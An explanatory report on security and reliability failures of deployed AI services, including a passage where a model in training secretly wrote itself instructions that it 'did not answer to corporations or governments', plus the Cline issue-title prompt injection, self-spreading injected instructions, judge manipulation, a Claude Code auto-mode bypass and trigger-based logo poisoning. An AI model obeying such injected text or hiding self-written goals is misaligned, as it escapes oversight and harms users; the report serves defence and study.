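An agent adds another loop around the model. If the payment system keeps returning "try again later", an agent without a limit may keep trying. The model also rereads the whole history on each turn, so an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn has read 5.05 million tokens after 100 turns (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000), although stored results from earlier turns can make most of these cheaper. Attackers can lengthen such runs through text that the agent reads. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, altered tool descriptions raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task.

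OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers all these cases. The entry concerns applications that let users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to outages, financial loss and theft of the model, if somebody collects enough answers to train a copy. It uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that run up the victim's bill under pay-per-use pricing, which they can do without causing an outage. The entry recommends limits on input size, request rates and processing time. It doesn't list output length separately, but its advice to stop any single request from using excessive resources would cover that.

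### A measured attack on ten models

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking requests that lead to very long reasoning. They tested these requests on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The most effective version produced replies averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary requests did. Averages for individual models ranged from 2,689 tokens for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. In a separate timing test on a server with eight graphics processors, seven requests of increasing strength took between 23 and 191 seconds each.

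They then simulated a server on which 10 per cent of requests were malicious, with four different limits on the length of a reply:

| Maximum reply (tokens) | Ordinary requests per minute without attack | With 10% malicious requests | Malicious share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8K | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16K | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32K | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

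At the highest limit, the attack halved the number of ordinary requests that the server could handle. But this simulated server handled one request at a time, so a long request delayed all those behind it. Modern servers process requests in batches and add a new one as soon as any other finishes.

Wang and colleagues tested a server of that kind with 16 places. When half to three quarters of the requests came from an attacker, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token, and later tokens arrived about 7 per cent more slowly. They also proved that, as long as the server has free memory and isn't close to full load, the average extra wait for the first token is at most T/B, however long the attacker's output is. T is the time the server needs to read the attacker's prompt, and B is the number of places.

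Their result holds only until the memory is full. The server must then keep new requests waiting, or interrupt running ones and later redo or reload their work. If it admits requests strictly in order, a large one at the front also blocks smaller ones behind it that would fit. Wang and colleagues deliberately pushed a server into this state and increased the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 742. Long outputs can therefore raise any service's costs, but they delay other users mainly when memory runs short.

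### Caps, budgets and timeouts

Filtering out malicious requests works poorly. Liu and colleagues checked both the request and the first 2,000 tokens of the reply, which flagged only 1.6 per cent of their attacks on one model. Length alone doesn't reliably indicate an attack either, because ordinary competition mathematics problems led to replies averaging 11,926 tokens across the ten models. A checker that is itself a language model can also be attacked. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that made such checkers generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual.

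A hard cap on the number of tokens limits the computation directly, even when an attack goes undetected. Asking the model to be brief is much weaker, because the model may not comply and the request guarantees no maximum length. In one study that Gu and colleagues cite, such a request shortened answers by about 48 per cent, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics.

The mail-order firm's replies run to about 200 tokens, so a cap of 1,000 would rarely affect a customer, and the output of a single reply would cost at most $0.0015 at the lower prices above. There is no such obvious limit for a service that answers mathematics questions. Qwen3-32B used an average of 1,394 tokens on short factual questions and 12,662 on competition problems, so a cap of 4,000 would suit the factual questions but cut off many answers to the competition problems. The user may then pay for an incomplete answer,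 or for none at all if the reasoning used up the whole allowance.

Timeouts have a similar cost, and they also depend on the load. On a busy server, an ordinary answer may run out of time.

A cap on each reply doesn't limit an agent's total usage, because the agent can make a thousand calls that each stay below the cap. A firm also needs a budget for the whole task, covering every model and tool call, and has to decide what happens if the budget runs out partway through an action such as a refund.

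Attackers can get around per-user limits by opening many accounts, while a limit on total requests can also block legitimate users. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which devices sent images they couldn't classify confidently to a shared cloud model. During an attack, 99 per cent of ordinary requests were answered within about 1.7 seconds. An overall limit on users who hadn't logged in cut that time to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the share of their legitimate requests that the system rejected from 2.8 to 52.1 per cent.

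### What encrypted packets reveal

Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading at once. The connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for websites, which hides the content but produces an encrypted message as long as the original plus a constant. A packet containing the token "days" is therefore four bytes shorter than one containing "business". Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can record the size and arrival time of every packet without decrypting anything.

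In 2024 Weiss and colleagues worked out the lengths of tokens in this way and trained a language model to guess sentences that matched those lengths. Cloudflare, which runs AI services, responded by adding text of random length to each token it sent.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of an encrypted conversation even if the service groups its tokens. The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and put each version to 28 models 100 times. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted traffic, trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, and tested them on 20 versions of the question kept out of the training.

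The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models and 71.2 per cent on the most resistant one, from Amazon. For most models, packet sizes revealed more than timing did.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, the classifiers could find a fifth of these conversations on 17 models without any false alarms. They rightly advise caution about this figure. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions and none had set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. For every 10,000 unrelated conversations, there would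 then be 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct flags, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The 100 questions were also close variations on a single theme, and a broad subject such as political dissent may be harder to recognise. However, the classifiers improved with more data, and an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the method outside research.

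### Padding and batching

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't reply. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar.

Tests on GPT-4o mini, which was both vulnerable and unusually hard to protect, show how much three defences achieve:

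| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

The scores remain high after padding, but Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its own service. Microsoft is judging its own fix, but the claim is plausible because an attacker needs a near-perfect classifier to find a rare topic. Before any fix, the classifier scored 93.4 per cent on the version of GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers. Even then, if it had to find a tenth of the on-topic conversations, only a projected 2.3 per cent of the conversations it flagged would be on topic.

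Batching adds little delay for the user, since five tokens take about 25 milliseconds at 204 tokens per second. In the simulation, it protected most of the models better than it protected GPT-4o mini, but it isn't reliable. Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, and the best classifier still scored 91.2 per cent on it.

Techniques that speed up generation can also leak information. When a server guesses several tokens ahead, for example, the packets show how many guesses were right. Gu and colleagues cite a study that used this to identify queries with over 90 per cent accuracy.

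Where the service allows it, a user can avoid the packet-by-packet pattern by turning streaming off and waiting for the whole reply. Anyone watching the traffic can still see the reply's total length, and researchers have found that this alone can reveal the target language of a translation. A service that returns one of two labels can hide which one it sent by padding both to the same size, which adds almost no data. Hiding the length of generated text requires padding every reply to the length of the longest one. If the mail-order firm padded its 200-token replies to its cap of 1,000 tokens, it would send about five times as much data. To hide the timing as well, it would have to make each customer wait about five seconds instead of one.

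## Output that becomes the next input

An agent that rereads its whole history on every turn also works from any mistakes in it. One model's output may also reach another model in a file, a message or a request to grade it, and some generated text ends up in the data developers use to train later models.

### One wrong statement in an agent's history

Suppose the mail-order firm's agent is looking for a missing parcel. The courier's page reads "held at depot", but the agent writes "parcel lost" in its notes. The note is now part of the context, and the agent responds sensibly to it by refunding 39.90, ordering a replacement and sending an apology. The payment system accepts the refund because the order is real and the amount is correct.

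If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error, the probability that n steps are all correct is 0.99^n. That is 90 per cent for 10 steps but only 37 per cent for 100.

Real errors aren't independent, and the figure of 37 per cent can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Agents correct some of their errors. If the payment system rejects a wrong order number, the agent can look the number up again. An agent that corrects nine in ten of its errors before anything depends on them reduces its effective error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so about 90 per cent of its 100-step runs end without an uncorrected error.

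Errors also cluster, because a false note makes later steps more likely to go wrong. Suppose the error rate in a 100-step run rises from 1 to 20 per cent per step after the first error. The average number of errors per run rises from one to about eight, but the share of error-free runs is still 37 per cent, since it depends only on the rate before the first error. Errors can also cluster by task. If a tenth of tasks have an error rate of 10 per cent per step and the rest have none, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but 90 per cent of runs are error-free and the others contain ten errors on average. Because the same average error rate can produce different shares of error-free runs, a developer who wants to know how many tasks an agent will complete has to count completed tasks.

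*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of failure in agents. It separates failures of reasoning and planning from failures of execution, because an error in the plan may only become visible much later, when a tool call fails. Ordinary error handling deals with the failed call, for instance by repeating it, which helps after a timeout but not if the agent based the call on an invented fact. The system proposed in the paper tries to trace the failure to its cause and can restore an earlier state. It has been demonstrated on only one agent, so it has no measured success rate. It would also be of little help in the parcel example, because no call fails there and restoring the agent's earlier state wouldn't bring back the money.

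During a long task, an agent's history may become too long for the context. The software then has the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, so the model can no longer check a mistake in the summary against the original. Willison relays a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a model in training summarised its programming work and then added instructions to itself, including that it did "not answer to corporations or governments". The model resumed the task without mentioning the instructions, and a later summary left them out. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour and described such additions as extremely rare.

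### The Cline incident

In February 2026, somebody published a tampered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. For seven weeks that winter, strangers had been able to give instructions to a separate agent that sorted Cline's bug reports.

Cline develops its software on GitHub, where any user can report a bug or make a request by opening a public issue. According to the company's account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline set up Claude on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues. Each new issue triggered Claude, no matter who opened it, and the software pasted the issue's title directly into the model's prompt. Claude could also run shell commands. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that Claude followed instructions in a title every time he tested this on a copy of the project.

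The sorting job could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. However, GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, which stores files so that each job doesn't have to download them again. A nightly job that published test versions had the credentials and reused files from this cache. Anyone who could run commands in the sorting job could therefore plant files there that the nightly job would run later.

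Khan reported this privately on 1 January. He tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks and received only an automatic ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan by email that they had valid Cline credentials. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old credentials. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the package registry, and the page where it checked the result didn't list the exposed token.

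At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Its code editor extensions, which have millions of users, were not affected.

The intruder probably got the token through an issue title. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and Khan calls the sorting job only the most obvious route. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from a stranger's copy of Cline. Khan hadn't published anything yet, but his test project was public, and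 Bargury thinks the intruder found the method there. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. The timing is consistent with an attack through the issue title, but the files that the package would have downloaded are gone. Bargury also concludes, from the harmless payload and the account's other activity, that the intruder was a bug hunter making a point.

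OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Endor Labs also judged the impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. Bargury thinks the severity could not be higher. The low rating fits what the release did to its users, but the same token would have let the intruder publish malware instead.

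Cline has since removed the sorting agent, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. Rizwan writes that letting a model with shell access read untrusted input in such a system is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Instructions that spread from one assistant to another

An injected instruction can also direct a model to copy that instruction into its output. In July 2026 Willison described a finding by Håkon Måløy about Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. If a user drafted a document from a source that contained hidden instructions, Copilot might copy them into the new document, which could then affect the next document drafted from it. After 144 days to work on a fix, Microsoft still had none for the whole class of attack.

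*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far such instructions can spread. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and private settings, each with 3 to 12 people who had their own assistants. The assistants had no shared memory, couldn't contact each other, and read and wrote files only when their users asked. Each run began with one poisoned file. To spread, the attack had to enter an assistant's long-term memory, get from there into a file the assistant later wrote for some other purpose, and then enter the memory of another assistant that read that file.

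| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The probabilities multiply along a chain, as they do over the steps of an agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the poisoned file affected at least one assistant in 80 per cent of runs, and each hand-over had an estimated 0.71 chance of continuing the chain. At these rates, 0.80 × 0.71³, or 29 per cent, of runs would reach a fourth assistant. The measured share is a little lower, partly because some simulations ended while the attack was still spreading. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the chance of continuing was 0.98.

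Assistants that read an infected file stored the goal in 69 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The limit on the spread was how often assistants came across such files. In a larger simulation with 30 assistants, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak like this, because the assistant may read the file again.

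These rates come from conditions that suited the attacker. The main version of the attack instructed assistants to send their new files to the attacker's service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without the service, the instructions degraded at every step as assistants summarised and reworded them. A firm could prevent this version by blocking connections to unknown servers. All the assistants in a run used the same model, and nothing screened what they stored. The researchers also tailored the attack to each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 jobs for Grok 4.6 because of the cost. The attack was then reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs, and they warn against concluding that the model is immune.

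In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs and goals that agents pass on by persuading each other, and concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited". Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The messages also changed as they passed between agents. In one chain, a claim that agents owed their existence to American technology became a remark about their dependence on x86 processors and Linux.

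A warning may work less well against an instruction that looks like part of the job, and many agents have no such warning. The two studies suggest that spread depends heavily on the setup, so neither gives a rate that a firm could apply to its own assistants.

### Models that grade other models' output

The mail-order firm could have a second model check each reply before the customer sees it. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define such a judge as

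R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the text or texts to grade, C is the context with the instructions and criteria, P_θ is the model's evaluation function and R is the result, such as a score or a ranking. The model receives X and C as one sequence of tokens, so the text it grades can influence the grade in the same way that a CV can influence a recruiter's system. The survey includes a 2024 attack in which injected text makes a judge select the attacker's answer over the others.

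The graded text doesn't need to contain an instruction. Suppose the judge outputs either "pass" or "fail". By the softmax formula, the probability of "pass" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(z_pass − z_fail)))

If the two logits are equal, the probability of "pass" is 0.5. If the reply includes the sentence "I have checked this against our refund policy", and this raises the difference between the logits to 2, the probability rises to 0.88, although nobody has checked anything. A model that writes confident replies can produce such a sentence without any attacker.

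Judges that compare two answers can also have position bias, meaning the order of the answers affects the verdict. A developer can run the comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that disagree, at twice the cost. Running both orders doesn't help with errors that the judge shares with the writer. For example, a judge trained on much the same public text may accept package names that the writer invented.

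A classifier that makes mistakes can still catch more dangerous commands than a tired person. Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands. Willison reports a test in which Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. In August 2026, soon after Anthropic published this result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. The classifier approved commands that looked harmless but started hidden code. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command Claude used.

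Developers also use judges in training, so a phrase that sways the judge can become more common in the next model's answers.

### Training on generated text

Much of what models produce ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. Models that repeatedly train on earlier models' output can undergo what researchers call model collapse, losing rare content first and eventually most of the variety in the original data.

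Suppose the firm has 100 letters from customers, one of which mentions a flickering bulb. A simple model learns that 1 per cent of letters mention flickering and generates 100 new letters at that rate. The next model trains only on these. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that none of them mentions flickering, in which case that model learns a rate of zero. In other sets of 100, two or three letters mention it, which keeps the average at 1 per cent. Later generations can reverse a rise, but once the rate reaches zero it stays there. Eventually, there is a 99 per cent chance that no letter mentions flickering and a 1 per cent chance that every letter does.

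The same happens to quantities such as the length of the letters. If each generation fits a normal distribution to 100 values by maximum likelihood, the expected variance is multiplied by 99/100 each time, and after 100 generations it is 37 per cent of the original. Larger samples slow this down. Real language models are more complicated, because softmax never gives any text a probability of exactly zero and the model can learn about rare things from related text. Sampling error still accumulates in them, though.

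Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text that the previous version had generated from Wikipedia articles. Given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, the model got only slightly worse.

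The dramatic result depends on throwing away the earlier data, which developers have little reason to do. If the firm keeps its 100 real letters and trains each new model on them plus 100 generated ones, at least one letter in 200 always mentions flickering. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing data with accumulating it for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line or plane to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulates, the newest batch in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). Accumulating data also prevented collapse in experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules.

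Even when the error stays bounded, it can be larger than it would be without synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed, again for a simplified kind of model, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop further data from improving the result. The practical effect seems to depend on the kind of generated text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained on mixtures with newly generated, textbook-style material showed some of the decline that the theory predicts. The study covered only one round of training on generated text,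 so it can't show what happens after many rounds.

Developers can keep old data, but they also need new text about recent events, and they often can't tell whether a model wrote it. A new model may maintain its average quality and still learn particular errors. For example, if people publish generated tutorials that mention a nonexistent software package, later models may learn the name and suggest it to more users, who will then try to install it. A firm that trains a small model on its own assistant's replies has an easier task, because it can label those replies when it stores them and keep the letters and answers that people wrote.

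## Services that generate and publish images automatically

Suppose the mail-order firm lets customers see its lamp in their own homes. A customer uploads a photo of a living room and writes, "Put the lamp on the small table." The service edits the photo and posts the result in a public gallery, and nobody at the firm looks at it first. A service like this typically has seven stages, and each can fail with or without an attacker:

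| Stage | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The photo includes a guest who never agreed to appear | Somebody uploads a stranger's photo, or one containing instructions for the model |
| Prompt rewriting | The new prompt asks for something different | Injected text changes the new prompt |
| Prompt check | The check blocks a harmless request | Somebody disguises a forbidden request |
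| Generation | The lamp has a fourth bulb, or the picture copies one from the training data | Poisoned training data adds a logo |
| Image check | The checker misses a fault that it wasn't built to find | Somebody exploits the checker's errors |
| Labelling | Other software strips the label | Somebody removes the label or puts it on a real photo |
| Publication | A mistake is public before anyone notices it | Somebody uses the gallery to humiliate another person |

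### Prompt rewriting

People tend to write short requests, but image models often work better with detailed descriptions. Some services therefore have a language model expand the request first. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3, and its API returned the revised prompt with the picture so that developers could compare it with the original.

For the living room, the rewriting model might add "warm evening light", which is harmless, or "a pair of matching lamps", which misleads a buyer. If the image model then draws the two lamps, a checker that compares the picture only with the new prompt finds nothing wrong, so it needs the customer's own words as well. The prompt check also needs both the customer's words and the text that the image model will receive, because the customer's words alone don't show what the rewriting model added.

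In February 2024, in the best-known case of an image service changing what people asked for, Google's Gemini drew people of various ethnicities as German soldiers of the Second World War and as America's founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and brought the feature back that August with a newer image model. In a blog post, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Many observers blamed prompt rewriting that added ethnic variety to requests. Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", so it remains unclear from his post how much of the fault lay in the rewriting and how much in the image model's training.

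Instructing an image model to vary people's appearance makes sense for a request like "a doctor", since the model might otherwise draw the same kind of person every time, but the instruction fails when the request already implies who should appear.

### Logos planted in training data

An image model can also add something that no version of the prompt mentions. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) further trained the open model Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy into its pictures even when the prompt asked for something unrelated, such as a campfire. The captions gave the model no word to connect with the toy, so it probably learned the toy as part of every picture.

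This can happen by accident. If the firm trains a model on a supplier's photos, and each photo has the supplier's logo in a corner, the model may add that logo to an image of a customer's living room.

To test a deliberate version, the researchers blended logos into objects in the training pictures and left the captions unchanged. They also tried a trigger, for example by putting the logo only into pictures of backpacks, so that it would appear when somebody asked for a backpack. These are the shares of generated pictures that contained the logo:

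| Training pictures with the logo | No trigger | Trigger: "backpack" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 8.5% |
| 5% | not reported | 48.5% |
| 10% | not reported | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | not reported |

With a trigger, poisoning 5 per cent of the pictures worked about as well as poisoning all of them without one.

Inspecting the pictures one at a time is a poor defence. In a mixed set of 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, people rejected few of the poisoned ones, and GPT-4o flagged them about as often as the originals. The poisoned model also seemed to work normally, scoring 0.313 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.314 without poisoning. Jang and colleagues had more success when they showed GPT-4o several training pictures together and asked about repeated patterns, but they did not test this on a large scale. Models trained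 on the poisoned model's pictures also drew the logos.

The attacker in this study supplies a dataset that somebody downloads to adapt an existing model. This is a realistic risk for hobbyists and small firms, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant a logo in a large commercial model, where an attacker would control a far smaller share of the data. A firm can also test the finished model. If a logo appears in 10.5 per cent of pictures, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 pictures is 1 − 0.895^50, or 99.6 per cent. The test is much less likely to reveal a logo tied to a trigger word, unless a test prompt happens to contain that word.

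### Signed metadata

The C2PA format labels a picture as generated by adding a signed record to the image file. The generating software fills the record with statements such as "an AI system made this picture" and a hash, a short value computed from the image data that changes completely if a single pixel does. It signs the record with a secret key. A program that reads the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks up the key's owner in a list of trusted signers.

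The record survives as long as software copies the file unchanged. A screenshot is a new file, so it has no record. Re-encoding, which many websites do to make uploads smaller, either drops the record or changes the data so that it no longer matches the hash. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed record describing the change. A missing record is not evidence of where a picture came from.

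False alarms are rare because forging a signature without the key is practically impossible. But the signature proves only who signed the record, and the record can still be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer showed that a fault let one camera sign a picture it had not taken.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. Developers usually train two neural networks together, one to hide a message in an image and one to read it. During training, software crops, compresses or recolours the images before the second network reads them, so the networks learn a pattern that survives such changes. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a watermark of this general kind.

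The reading network always returns a message, even for a photo with no watermark, so the developer has to decide how close a match must be. Suppose the message has 48 bits and the detector reports a watermark if at least 41 are right. If an unmarked photo gives random bits, the probability of a false alarm is

Σ C(48, k) / 2^48 ≈ 3.1 × 10^−7

where k runs from 41 to 48 and C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. That is about one photo in 3.2 million. If compression leaves each bit of a marked picture with a 90 per cent chance of being read correctly, the detector finds about 90 per cent of marked pictures. At 80 per cent per bit it finds only 23 per cent. Lowering the threshold would find more of them but raise the number of false alarms.

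In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) adapted the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every picture it produced carried a watermark. They reported detecting the watermark in more than 90 per cent of pictures cropped to a tenth of their original content, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. A screenshot normally keeps such a watermark because it barely changes the pixels. The reported rates cover ordinary editing, but other researchers have shown that a determined person can remove watermarks or copy them onto real photos.

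Detectors that look for traces left by the generation process, rather than a deliberately added mark, have been less precise. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its detector recognised about 98 per cent of DALL·E 3 pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of pictures not made by AI. If one picture in 100 came from DALL·E 3 and the rest were not made by AI, up to about a third of the flags would be wrong. The detector also flagged only 5 to 10 per cent of pictures from other companies' models.

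Metadata and watermarks work well together. Metadata can hold a detailed record, and a watermark can carry a number that lets software find that record again after a website has stripped it from the image. But neither protects a person shown in a humiliating picture, because the picture can do harm even if everyone knows it is fake.

### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request and posted many of them publicly on the social network X. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which examined whether both companies complied with Canada's private-sector privacy law.

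People could use Grok through its own app and website, through a chat window inside X, or by mentioning the account @Grok in a conversation on X. In the app, website and chat window, others could see a picture only if the user shared a link. @Grok replied in the conversation, so in public threads it published its pictures by default. The account could generate images from March 2025 and edit them from about a month later. In July, xAI gave Grok a new model that was better at preserving a person's face during editing. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including those posted by other people.

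The button's role in what followed is not entirely clear, because it sent users to Grok's separate website and the commissioner found that the problem arose mainly through @Grok. However, the button made editing a stranger's photo an ordinary feature of the network.

The companies told the commissioner that Grok's safeguards included filters on requests and outputs, including classifiers that looked for certain key words. They said they also compared images with lists of known child abuse images. Such lists help detect copies of catalogued images, but they don't include newly generated ones. The companies said that "adversarial users" deliberately got around the safeguards.

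An image checker also cannot determine consent from a picture. Neither company had a process for asking the people depicted. The companies argued that obtaining consent was not their job because users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network, but concluded that the safeguards then had to prevent such images altogether.

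Before the scandal, xAI's privacy assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The company did not assess @Grok separately, reasoning that the account only gave people another way to use existing features. The same model did process the same kind of data, but @Grok also published the output automatically, which is why the commissioner required a separate assessment.

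Nobody knows exactly how many images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave an estimate of 1.8 million for nearly the same period. The commissioner took no position on the number. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made in its separate app. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) described a smaller study by AI Forensics, whose figures for minors rely on age estimates from another AI model, Google's Gemini.

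The companies began investigating on December 28. On January 8, xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other two versions on January 14. X later said violations had fallen by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not given the baseline for that figure, and that more than ten days was too long to wait for the first technical measures.

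Both companies disputed the findings. They said such material has no place on their platforms and they were taking all reasonable steps against it, including better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing. They refused to suspend image generation but agreed to annual outside audits. In June the commissioner still considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that the new safeguards worked. He can't fine them or force them to comply (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026).

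The UK regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but its investigation of X is still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties concerning illegal content and had not yet issued provisional findings. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of one-to-one generation.

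The European Commission is also investigating. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or connected to it closely enough that X should have included it. Her article is an opinion piece based on a forthcoming study, and the Commission has not yet decided whether X had to include Grok.

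### The EU ban and the duty to label

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

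The ban covers apps made for this purpose and, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), services that fail to protect sufficiently against such misuse. A general image editor could therefore break the law even if its developer never intended anyone to make intimate images with it. If the mail-order firm's service accepts photos of people, the firm needs to ask its supplier which requests the model blocks and how the supplier has tested this. What counts as sufficient protection is still unsettled because the Commission's guidelines are a draft, open for comments until January 8, 2027.

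Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes has started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

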